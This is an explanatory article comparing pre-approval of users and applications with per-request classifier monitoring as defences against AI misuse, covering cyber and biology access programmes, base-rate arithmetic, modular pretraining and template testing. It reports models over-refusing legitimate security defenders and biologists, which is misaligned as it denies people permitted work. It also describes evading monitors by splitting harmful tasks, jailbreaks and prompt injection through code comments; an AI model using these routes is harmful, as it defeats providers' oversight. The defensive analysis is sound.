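# Static pre-approval and per-request monitoring as defences against AI misuse

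## The two defences and what each can know

A company that serves an AI model over a network can use static pre-approval and per-request monitoring to limit misuse. In pre-approval, or a static check, the company decides before any requests arrive to allow a particular user, application or pattern of use. In per-request monitoring, or a dynamic check, an automatic system checks each request, each answer or both while the model is in use. Misuse here means that a person deliberately gets an AI system to do harm against the developer's wishes, as defined in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The two defences use different evidence, so each can catch things that the other misses.

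### The provider, its customers and their users

The provider runs the model on its own computers. Its customers, who may be companies, software developers or private individuals, hold accounts and send requests over the internet. They often do this through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another in a fixed format. Many customers build the model into their own applications. The people who use these applications are the customers' end users, and the provider may have no dealings with them. OpenAI concedes in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may see less of who is asking, and why, when requests come through someone else's platform.

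Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) described this arrangement in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, when the services on sale were mostly things like face recognition and translation, and their description still fits. The services are generic, so one customer can use an object-recognition model to run a warehouse while another uses the same model for video surveillance. Access is on demand, and a customer can sign up without speaking to anyone at the provider. The provider can still record a good deal, and has to record some of it because it charges by the request. Javadi and colleagues list the time, size and network address of each request, the request itself, the answer, anything the system computes along the way, and profiles of normal use built from all of these. The list doesn't include the customer's purpose, though a provider can sometimes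 guess it from the rest.

Both defences need the request to pass through the provider's machines. People who can download a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it on their own machines instead. Clifford points out in *Preventing AI Misuse* that they can then often switch off a filter by editing a few lines of code.

### Timing, evidence and duration

A provider makes a pre-approval decision once and can take days over it. The evidence comes from outside the conversation with the model, such as identity documents, a company's registration, a contract, or a written account of the intended use. Shah and colleagues compare this with banking, where the law requires banks to verify each customer's identity, and with DNA synthesis, where US guidance recommends companies check that a buyer is a legitimate scientist. They split the review into a use-case policy, which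 sets out which purposes justify access to the model's riskier abilities, and a user policy, which sets out which people the provider will trust with them. The decision stands until it expires or the provider withdraws it, and it covers thousands of future requests.

A monitor has seconds at most to assess a request, because the user is waiting for the answer. It usually relies on a classifier, a model that scores how likely text is to be harmful. Shah and colleagues list six kinds of input that such a check could use: the user's prompt, the model's answer, the conversation so far, the same user's earlier conversations, other users' conversations, and background information about the user. Pre-approval collects this background information, so a monitor with access to the approval records combines the two defences. Without those records, it works from text and usage logs, and makes a new decision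 for each request.

### One request from two senders

A company might hire a penetration tester to break into its systems and find the weak points before a criminal does. The tester gives the model the source code of the company's login page, points to a flaw, and asks whether an attacker could exploit it and, if so, for code that demonstrates how. A criminal who has stolen the source code could send exactly the same request.

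The request is serious enough to concern a provider. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) grades requests by how much of an attack the model would carry out. It rates a scan of private code for common vulnerabilities as a minimal contribution, and a scan that also produces exploits as a meaningful one.

If a tester and a criminal send the same text, a monitor that reads only that text must give both the same score. Reading the answer as well does not help, since the model has no basis for answering the two differently. The tester could add a sentence of explanation, but the criminal can type that sentence too. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) bases its proposal on this point, because users can easily make up the context they supply in a chat, whereas ID checks, institutional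 affiliations and official certificates are hard to fake.

What users write about themselves does affect how models respond, but not in a useful way. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for identical actions, one of them with an openly malicious opening. All three refused that one and complied with the other, so an attacker need only leave the opening out. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate prompts from a US college competition in which student teams defend live networks against professional attackers. The models, all from 2024, refused 21.8% of the prompts in which students signalled that they were authorised, but only 11.6% of the others. When refused prompts were rewritten without the signal, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, though some of that drop may be chance, since a refused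 prompt sometimes succeeds when it is resubmitted unchanged. These refusals came from the models themselves rather than a separate monitor, and newer models may behave differently. But the designer of a monitor faces the same problem, because criminals would learn to claim authorisation if doing so got their requests approved.

The approver, by contrast, can read the tester's contract, call the client and look up the tester's certificates. But the approver decides before any request exists, and so cannot know whether the tester will later try the model on a system the contract doesn't cover or lend the account to a friend. The criminal may well never apply, in which case the outcome depends on how the provider treats people it has not approved.

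A request or capability is dual use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Suppose 100 people send the exploit request in the same words, and 98 are testers and two are criminals. The classifier gives all 100 the same score, so the provider can either refuse everyone, including the 98 testers, or answer everyone, including the two criminals. No improvement in the classifier will change those numbers. If the provider has already vetted 90 of the testers and answers only people it has vetted, it refuses just eight testers, along with both criminals unless one of them has talked their way through the vetting.

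Linder and colleagues instead advise providers to ignore stated intent and judge the technical content, weighing what a request would add to an attack against what it would do for defenders and how often legitimate users need it. This is probably the best rule available to a provider that knows nothing about its users, and it is at least consistent. All 100 senders still get the same answer, though, and Linder and colleagues suggest extending the rule with tiers of access for verified users.

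### Counting the errors

Many harmful requests do differ in wording from legitimate ones, and for these the classifier's accuracy matters. A classifier might give each request a score between 0 and 1. The provider chooses a threshold, and the system refuses or further checks any request that scores above it. With a threshold of 0.8, the system stops a request that scores 0.83 and answers one that scores 0.79.

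Suppose next that a provider receives a million requests a day and that 100 of them are harmful. The base rate, meaning the share of all requests that are in fact harmful, is 1 in 10,000. If the monitor stops 90 of the 100, its detection rate is 90%. A false refusal is a legitimate request that the defence blocks, and in this example it happens to one legitimate request in 1,000. The day then looks like this, in round numbers:

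| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

The monitor refuses 1,090 requests, and only 90 of them, about 8%, are harmful. People tend to guess a far higher figure because they look at the detection rate and forget how rare harmful requests are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the same arithmetic to software that watches a computer network for break-ins. A small installation might log a million records a day, about 20 of them from real intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion but wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, only two out of three alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop caring about alarms well before the share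 fell that low.

Newer detectors have the same base-rate problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) concerns a related threat, outsiders taking over an AI agent while it works for someone else. One detector in the paper scored well on the usual summary measure of accuracy. But with its threshold set to catch about 80% of attacks, and with attacks making up 2% of cases, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, only 0.4% of its alerts would be true.

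How much false alerts matter depends on what follows them. A user who meets one false refusal in 1,000 requests will usually just rephrase the request. A thousand mistakes a day is more serious if each alert means that an employee reads the conversation or the customer loses the account. Production systems can do better than the invented example. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes one that refused only 0.05% of live traffic, or one request in 2,000. It achieved this rate by sending any exchange whose first score passed a threshold to a second classifier.

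An average can also hide which users are most affected. Among the students Campbell and colleagues studied, the refusal rate was zero for help with reading logs, 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for hardening systems against attack. Similarly, the hijacking detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless cases that resemble harmful ones. So a provider with a very low overall rate of false refusals may still refuse a penetration tester several times a day.

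Pre-approval changes these calculations because it changes the base rate of harmful requests. An approved channel is the account, workspace, key or product through which pre-approved requests arrive. If vetting is good enough that only one in a million requests through that channel is harmful, the monitor from the table would wrongly refuse about 1,000 requests for each harmful one sent. That is a strong reason to loosen the threshold for approved customers, but doing so makes a mistaken approval more harmful, because a criminal who gets approved also faces the looser threshold.

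### What a provider can approve and what it can monitor

An approval can attach to a person, an organisation, an application or a fixed pattern of use, and how much the approver knows in advance depends heavily on which. If the approval covers an individual penetration tester, the approver knows who will write the requests but not what they will contain. If it covers the tester's firm, the approver knows even less about who will write them, since staff come and go, although the firm has a reputation and contracts to lose. The firm might also sell an application that accepts a customer's code and returns a list of flaws. The approver can then examine the instructions the application sends to the model and what its customers get back. A fixed pattern of use is narrower still. For example, the same program might send the same instructions every night with that day's new code attached, and the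 approver can read everything in that request beforehand except the code.

A provider can monitor the request, the answer, the exchange (both together) or the account's history. Checking the request lets the system refuse before the model starts answering, but a harmless-looking question can draw out a harmful answer. Checking the answer catches some of those cases, but an answer such as a list of numbered steps can be hard to interpret without the question. A classifier that reads the whole exchange avoids that difficulty.

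None of these three checks can deal with someone who splits a harmful task into harmless pieces. Wybitul gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A student might ask this, and so might someone who wants to modify a virus to escape the immune system and knows the model would refuse to help with that directly. Linder and colleagues accept that their framework has this weakness because it judges each prompt in isolation.

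An account's history is the natural place to look for such splitting. It also shows when a customer departs from its own normal use or repeatedly triggers the filter, which Clifford treats as grounds for a warning, reduced access or a ban. Javadi and colleagues caution that such patterns usually indicate only possible misuse, so somebody still has to investigate.

### Combining the two

Most deployed systems use both defences. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describe two such schemes for security work. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), on how to give cyber defenders better AI than attackers get, likewise treats identity checks, controls on what the model will do, and monitoring as parts of one infrastructure.

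Either defence can come first. In Wybitul's proposal, the classifier first sorts the model's answer into a category such as high-risk virology, and the system then checks whether the user holds the credential for that category. Most users never ask for anything in a restricted category, so they never need vetting. The alternative is to approve users first and monitor them afterwards. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* suggests provisional access, with the provider periodically reviewing how the customer has used it. Shah and colleagues want continued monitoring to confirm that approved users' queries match their declared purpose.

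A designer therefore has to decide how to divide the work between the two defences. In the penetration tester's case, the provider can use pre-approval to decide who may ask for exploits, and use a monitor to flag requests that no longer resemble the job the tester described. Other uses may need hardly any checking after approval, and a few may be too dangerous to allow on approval alone.

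## Approving people and organisations in advance

Providers have built detailed approval schemes for cybersecurity, where models often refuse people who have a good reason to ask. By August 2026 many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can be followed from application to withdrawal because the company publishes its rules in detail. The programme at first loosened safeguards only on the Opus and Sonnet models, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains. A revision in October 2026 added Claude Mythos, the company's most capable line for security and biology research, and replaced the single tier with three.

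### The three tiers

Users don't need approval to have Claude review code or patch known flaws. The programme is for people whose security work the safeguards block. Anthropic groups them by how close their work comes to a real attack.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
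| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The penetration tester with the flawed login page would need Red Team Access and would have to get it through an employer. Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, who report flaws to companies for a reward, can get only Defense Access. A company that runs a power grid usually belongs in that tier too, since most of its security staff do defensive work.

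Every tier still bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so a tester who asks about biological viruses faces the same restrictions as everyone else.

### Application, identity and evidence

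An owner or administrator submits one application for the organisation, from the account in which it will use the model. Approval doesn't carry over to the organisation's other accounts. An individual shows an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work and accept the terms.

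The Defense Access procedure mostly establishes who the applicant is, and Anthropic still relies on the applicant's own description of the work. Red Team Access requires outside evidence, and the amount depends on who is applying.

An established testing firm needs only one proof in its own name. It can be an accreditation such as CREST, full membership of an international forum of incident response teams, a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, or a listing as a body that assigns CVE numbers. A smaller firm with none of these must satisfy four conditions together:

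- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

A company's in-house team has to show that the company runs a serious security programme, for instance with a current ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. The team must also name its lead, give its approximate size, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand, and supply certificates, published work or a redacted internal report. Government teams must give the same evidence about themselves but don't have to show that they are part of a wider security programme.

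Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check at the source, such as an entry in a public registry. A screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Checking at the source deals with forged credentials, but even genuine evidence has limits. A certificate shows that someone knows how to break into systems, which a criminal may know too. A promise that a manager will authorise every test can't be checked at the time of approval, because nobody has planned those tests yet. The evidence probably helps mainly by making false applications harder and by tying the account to a firm with a reputation to lose.

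Applicants for Specialized Access must also show that they have authority to test critical systems, and list what they cannot do under Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government review each application together in depth.

The company also checks the applicant's own defences, since a thief who takes over an approved account gets everything the approval unlocked. For Defense Access, an organisation must attest, which means only giving its word, that its staff log in with a password and a second proof of identity, and that it replaces its API keys (secret strings that programs send to identify their account) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the login must also resist phishing, meaning that a fake website can't capture it, and the tier will no longer allow static or long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends having software prove its own identity to obtain short-lived credentials.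 The upper two tiers already require phishing-resistant login, along with company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff.

### Decision, technical grant and withdrawal

An applicant who requests a high tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while the review continues. Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days. This lets an honest firm replace a wrong document, but it also lets a dishonest one find out which documents work.

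In most products, approval doesn't turn on the extra capabilities automatically. For access through the API, the customer's administrator must pick or create a workspace other than the default one, add the people who need the extra capabilities, and turn the tier on for that workspace alone. In the upper two tiers, every administrator counts towards the seat limit, and if the organisation exceeds it, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. These settings restrict the extra capabilities to the people who need them, so a request from the marketing department is still subject to the ordinary safeguards. On small-business "Team" plans, however, approval covers every user.

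The administrator can add colleagues later without a new application, but in the upper tiers they must belong to the team named in the application. Anthropic therefore vets the organisation and the team's credentials, while the organisation chooses the individuals. Work for the organisation's own customers needs a separate approval for each service or product.

Anthropic continues to monitor participants after approving them. By default, it retains their data so that it can look for misuse, and it keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The published rules give no expiry date for approval and describe no periodic renewal. In practice, new conditions partly take the place of renewal, since a Defense Access customer's old keys will no longer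 work if it ignores the December rules.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its scheme in February 2026 as a pilot, with an invitation-only route to more permissive models. The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, and Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. OpenAI accepts individuals aged 18 or over for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red.

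OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the steps for an organisation. The organisation fills in an intake form, the company Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then checks its eligibility and suitability. If OpenAI approves, an administrator enables the tier for particular users or projects. Organisations with Red must make their staff log in through a single company system. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that needs a further approval, the API by default accepts requests only from network addresses on an agreed list.

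OpenAI sets stricter login rules for individuals than Anthropic does. They need a paid plan, OpenAI's Advanced Account Security setting, and at least one physical security key, a small device that stores a login secret nobody can copy from it. A passkey on a phone doesn't count. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. Someone who later removes the key can lose approval, and must then repeat the identity check and reapply.

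After approval, reduced refusals stay off until somebody turns them on. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, the user does this with a toggle. A tester can therefore write ordinary code under standard safeguards and switch to reduced refusals only for work that needs them.

The tier determines which models the toggle affects. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only Red does so on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. A defender approved only for Blue may therefore see the old refusals return after moving to a newer model. This is inconvenient, but it lets OpenAI reconsider how much trust each new model requires without vetting everybody again.

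### Counterparts in biology

Anthropic's publicly available Fable models carry strong biology safeguards. In August 2026, Fable 5 passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Opus 5, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledged that professional biologists couldn't yet use Fable 5 for their research. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the company was setting up an access programme with the US government at the time and had enrolled the first participants. Researchers can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

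OpenAI has separate routes for its general models and its specialised ones. The terms in its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* cover the general models and mostly concern how an institution supervises its own people. The applicant's research must fit the institution's mission. The institution needs channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. If somebody uses the access in breach of the terms and a third party sues, the institution pays, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to that.

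The specialised family, GPT-Rosalind, also has two tiers. Discovery supports everyday work such as literature reviews and planning experiments, while Research gives access to stronger models for frontier biology. OpenAI monitors Discovery customers more strictly than Research customers, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. This fits the base-rate argument, since a more thoroughly vetted group should send fewer harmful requests.

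### What approval can unlock

A provider can give an approved customer looser classifiers on the same model, a model trained to refuse less, or a capability that other customers' models lack. The schemes above mix these three kinds of access, which protect against different things.

Loosening the classifiers is the simplest way to give approved users more access. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model with different safeguards, and Daybreak Blue began as access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber filters. A developer can loosen the classifiers for one request and restore them for the next. However, this doesn't remove refusals that the model learned in training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results on an internal set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together.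 GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. Removing the filters therefore barely helps a customer who needs working attack chains. The set leaves out the ordinary defensive work that Blue is meant for, so these results don't measure how useful Blue is for that work.

Such a customer needs a more permissive model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0% of the same requests, up from 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of the difference. When a user asks for a working exploit of a published vulnerability, the default GPT-5.5 declines and instead offers a scanner that checks for the flaw. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access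 writes the exploit but declines to run it against a live website, which GPT-5.5-Cyber will do.

In both arrangements the ordinary model still has the dangerous knowledge, so an unapproved user can get it by finding a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Reserving a capability for approved customers prevents this, as long as the model everyone else uses lacks that capability.

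Training on specialised tasks provides a little of this separation. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into exploits, but worse on a test that included writing up the findings. Sol also did best on a harder exploit test with a limit of 300 turns. The two models perform too similarly to say that Sol's users lack the capability. A cleaner separation would require training one model without any text on, say, virology and another with it. Five combinations of capabilities would require five full training runs.

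### Building removable capabilities into one model

A method from July 2026 aims to get the same result from a single run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call it gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. A language model consists of a stack of layers, and much of the processing in each layer happens in a block called an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as a shared core and adds a small extra block for each sensitive field. With four fields, the output of the enlarged block for an input x is

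E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + m₄E₄(x) + m₅E₅(x)

where E₁ is the core, E₂ to E₅ are the four extra modules, and each m is 1 if the provider has switched that module on and 0 if not. Four switches give 16 possible combinations. A vetted virologist could get the virology module and nothing else.

This only works if knowledge of virology ends up in the virology module, and the training procedure pushes it there. When the model trains on a virology paper, both the core and the virology module process the text. The resulting correction always changes the module, but it changes the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). When the model trains on ordinary text, the correction always changes the core. Occasionally a randomly chosen module is also active, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

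Roland and colleagues compare each model with a baseline trained normally on everything. A model's score in a field is the fraction of the baseline's full training that the baseline needed to match the model's error in predicting text from that field. A score of 1 means the model is as good as the finished baseline. An ideal model would score at least 1 on fields it should know and 0 on fields it shouldn't.

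The researchers first tried the method on a small model trained on children's stories, giving four of the 48 topics their own modules. With the module for alien encounters on, the model scored 0.99 on stories about them. With the module for deadlines off, it scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without any. So a model with no training on a topic can still score well above 0, because a general grasp of English is enough to predict much of any story.

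The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The sensitive fields were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM roughly matched separately trained models in both the knowledge it kept and the knowledge it removed, using a fifth of the training compute. It also resisted relearning about as well as they did when the experimenters tried to teach a missing field back with around half a million tokens (word fragments) of text. The same attack mostly reversed the effects of an "unlearning" method, which trains a finished model to forget.

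A rival method, LoRA, trains small add-ons for a model whose core has never seen the sensitive text. It did about as well as GRAM in the basic comparison, with the same training compute. GRAM did better when several fields were switched on at once, and when half the training text was not labelled by field. In the second case, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed fields, which was lower, and so better, than the 0.85 scored by both LoRA and separate training. That case matters because nobody can label all the text that goes into a large model.

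Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal got more effective as the models grew. This is encouraging, but they did only one run at each of the two largest sizes and didn't test models as large as the leading commercial ones. They also didn't test whether later training a model to follow instructions blurs the separation. They measured how well the models predict text, which is only indirect evidence of whether a model could help with an attack.

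Roland and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping fields are a deeper difficulty. Nuclear physics is fairly easy to separate from the other things a model should know. But finding a flaw in a login page takes much the same knowledge as writing a secure one, so switching off a cybersecurity module might make the assistant worse for ordinary programmers or leave it useful to attackers. GRAM may therefore suit biology better than cybersecurity, where approval schemes are most developed.

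### What approval costs

The most obvious drawback is the time reviewers need. If a Red Team application took three hours to check, 2,000 of them would keep three or four people busy for a year. Software can match a face to a passport, but a person has to judge whether a redacted test report is genuine. Anthropic already attributes its longer Red Team reviews to high demand.

Applicants bear the delay while they wait for approval. A company that discovers an intruder on Monday might get Defense Access by Wednesday. That is a long time during an attack, so a sensible security team applies before it needs access. Customers who reach Mythos through a cloud company wait about five more business days after approval.

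The rules also shut out legitimate users. A freelance penetration tester can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access as an individual. A new firm with no accreditation or CVE credit has to wait until its registration is a year old. Access also depends on location. Daybreak isn't available in every region. GPT-Rosalind launched only for qualified enterprise customers in the United States, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI's academic plan for it still accepts only labs at US universities. When the US government lifted export controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations. A hospital in Nairobi may need protection as much as one in Boston, but its security staff are likely to have fewer of the certificates and registry entries that make an application easy to approve.

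Mistakes in vetting can be hard for an applicant to correct. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised, but those users had to reapply with no guarantee of success. When an applicant fails verification, OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule the result or say which check the applicant failed.

Applicants also give up privacy. They may have to hand over a passport and a photograph of their face, and they usually can no longer choose to have the provider store none of their requests. A penetration tester's requests can include a client's source code and a list of its unrepaired flaws, which the client may have forbidden anyone to share. Anthropic lets some organisations that are already exempt from retention keep their exemption. It is also preparing a system that runs automated safety checks on data in storage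 that the customer controls. Until that is ready, customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock can join the Cyber Verification Program only if they have such an exemption, because Bedrock doesn't yet let Anthropic's staff review the requests that automatic checks flag.

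## Approving an application or a fixed pattern of use in advance

A provider that approves an application can test its answers before anyone uses it, whereas vetting a firm doesn't reveal what its staff and customers will ask the model to do. These tests prove less when the application gives its users more freedom. OpenAI faced this problem early, when it individually reviewed applications built on its GPT-3 language model.

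### OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications

OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API in June 2020. OpenAI (2020) gave misuse as one reason for not releasing the weights. Every application had to pass a review before it went live. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were.

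OpenAI counted open-endedness heavily against an applicant because it was worried about applications that let people easily generate large amounts of text from any prompt. Such an application gives users access to nearly everything the model can do, so approving it in effect approves any use they think of, including spam. A developer could narrow the application by keeping it to one topic, limiting the length of inputs and outputs, filtering the text, restricting who could use it, or having a person check the results.

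OpenAI's review form asked for a video of up to two minutes for each feature, showing how the application responded to several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate. Developers also stated how much text a user could enter, how long the output could be, who would use the application, and what safeguards it had. They could add a few sample prompts. OpenAI aimed to reply within two business days. According to *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021), the form also asked for a LinkedIn profile and plans for growth. Reviewers learned a good deal about the application's design from the form, but it was a light test of the application's behaviour. The developer chose the inputs in the video, and a dishonest developer could change the application after approval.

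Developers could use published guidelines to judge whether an application was likely to be approved. Tingiris built an example application that answered questions only from a file of answers supplied by the developer, and judged it "almost-always approvable". Chatbots needed a clear purpose. A developer in the forum thread *Confused with the use case guideline* quoted a rule that OpenAI sometimes approved summarisers if they took at most a paragraph of input, or 150 tokens, and used OpenAI's content filter. The developer asked whether the limit applied to the user's whole text or to each call to the model, and understood from the replies that splitting 600 tokens into four calls might be acceptable. If so, the rule limited each request but not what a user could do with several.

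Some of the limits also addressed the wrong threat, because a reviewer can only set conditions against the kinds of misuse that somebody has thought of. OpenAI had capped the length of outputs because it expected propagandists to generate long misleading articles. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that a pilot study found the caps had little effect on policy violations, and that the company had come to think short posts might be the greater risk. By then it had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, some for purposes it hadn't expected to be common, such as promoting dubious medical products.

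### The end of mandatory review

OpenAI (2021) removed the waitlist on 18 November 2021. Developers in supported countries could sign up and experiment immediately, but OpenAI still reviewed applications before they went live. The company also banned some kinds of content, including adult content, because its system couldn't reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. It hoped to allow some of this content later as its filters improved.

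According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), from 25 October 2022 developers still had to submit their applications but no longer had to wait for approval. From 9 November, they didn't have to register applications at all, and OpenAI relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations. OpenAI publicised the change months later, in March 2023, in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, which credits better automated monitoring.

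Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* quotes a further reason from OpenAI, which was that reviewers had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps". This could mean that the review added little, or that the published rules had discouraged people with unacceptable ideas from applying. In the second case, the review had more effect than the number of rejections suggests, but the approval rate alone can't show which explanation is right.

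OpenAI still requires approval for the most open-ended services. Since 20 November 2026, a company has needed permission to let third parties use OpenAI's models directly, but not to build a model into its own application. Some restrictions on applications are now conditions of use for developers. Under Databricks' *Mitigation requirements*, customers must limit chat applications built on OpenAI's models to a topic or a set of source material, so that users can't ask the model unrestricted questions.

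### Anthropic's three classes of customer-facing use

Anthropic reviews applications in advance where it has loosened its safeguards. Under the Cyber Verification Program, customer-facing work needs its own approval, and Anthropic sorts this work into three classes.

| Class | What the firm's customer can do | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have produced with Claude and reviewed | Open |
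| Constrained product | Use a defensive security tool without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Open for Defense Access only, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Use any other product, such as one that lets customers prompt the model | Not yet open |

The applicant explains how the service or product works and what customers receive from it. The applicant also names a security contact and a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Firms that serve customers without this approval break the programme's terms and can lose their access.

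A testing firm that runs Claude on a client's code and writes a report is providing a managed service. If the firm instead sells a website where clients upload code and get back a list of flaws, the website can qualify as a constrained product. Adding a chat box makes the product unconstrained, because any subscriber could ask for a working exploit through the firm's account, which has loosened safeguards. Approving the chat box would therefore extend the firm's privileges to subscribers Anthropic has not vetted.

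Hiding the raw output provides separate protection. The website might show only a file name, line number and severity rating for each flaw. If a client hides an instruction in a code comment and the model obeys by writing an exploit, the website won't display it. However, a criminal who uploads stolen code still gets a list of its flaws without having to trick the model. The product's design limits how much help the criminal gets, but it can't establish who owns the code, which is a good reason to keep and monitor the data even for a constrained product.

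### Testing every prompt in a fixed template

Some applications are narrow enough for a provider to test every prompt they can send. For example, a tool that writes security advice for small businesses might ask the user to choose a type of business, a type of system and a topic from three menus of 20 options each, then insert the choices into fixed instructions. This tool has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible prompts, and a provider can run them all in an afternoon.

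A single free-text field makes it impossible to test every input. If the field holds ten characters, each a lower-case letter or a space, it can contain 27¹⁰ different entries, or about 206 trillion. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take six and a half years for one combination of menu choices and about 52,000 years for all 8,000 combinations. A field that can hold a paragraph or a file of code has far too many possible entries to test them all.

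Even with menus alone, running each prompt once isn't enough, because models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt safely one time and harmfully the next. Suppose a prompt produces a harmful answer with probability p. If the samples are independent, the chance that n of them are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 3% and n is 100, this is about 5%. So 100 clean samples of one prompt show only, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below about 3%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of clean samples.

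The provider could take 100 samples of each of the 8,000 prompts. If all 800,000 are clean, the same rule limits the average failure rate across the menu to about 4 in a million. But one prompt could fail 3% of the time while the others never fail, and the average would still be just under 4 in a million. An attacker who finds that prompt can send it repeatedly and will get a harmful answer about once in every 33 tries.

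To protect against this, the provider needs a limit that holds for all 8,000 prompts at once. With that many prompts, there are many chances for an unsafe one to pass by luck, so the limit has to be looser for the same number of samples.

| Clean samples of each prompt | Total samples | Limit for one chosen prompt | Limit for the average | Limit for every prompt at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800,000 | 3% | 4 in a million | 11% |
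| 1,000 | 8 million | 0.3% | 0.4 in a million | 1.2% |
| 12,000 | 96 million | 0.025% | 0.03 in a million | 0.1% |

If each sample cost one cent, the first row would cost $8,000 and the last $960,000. Somebody also has to judge the answers. People can't read 800,000 of them, so a classifier would judge most, and any harmful answers it missed would weaken the result. If it catches 90% of harmful answers, the 3% limit for a single prompt rises to about 3.3%.

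The cheapest row is probably enough for a tool that gives basic security advice, where one bad answer would do little damage. A failure rate of one in 1,000 may be too high for a tool that could reveal part of a method for making a pathogen, and its provider would do better to remove the dangerous menu options or check the answers as well.

### What a provider can settle before a request arrives

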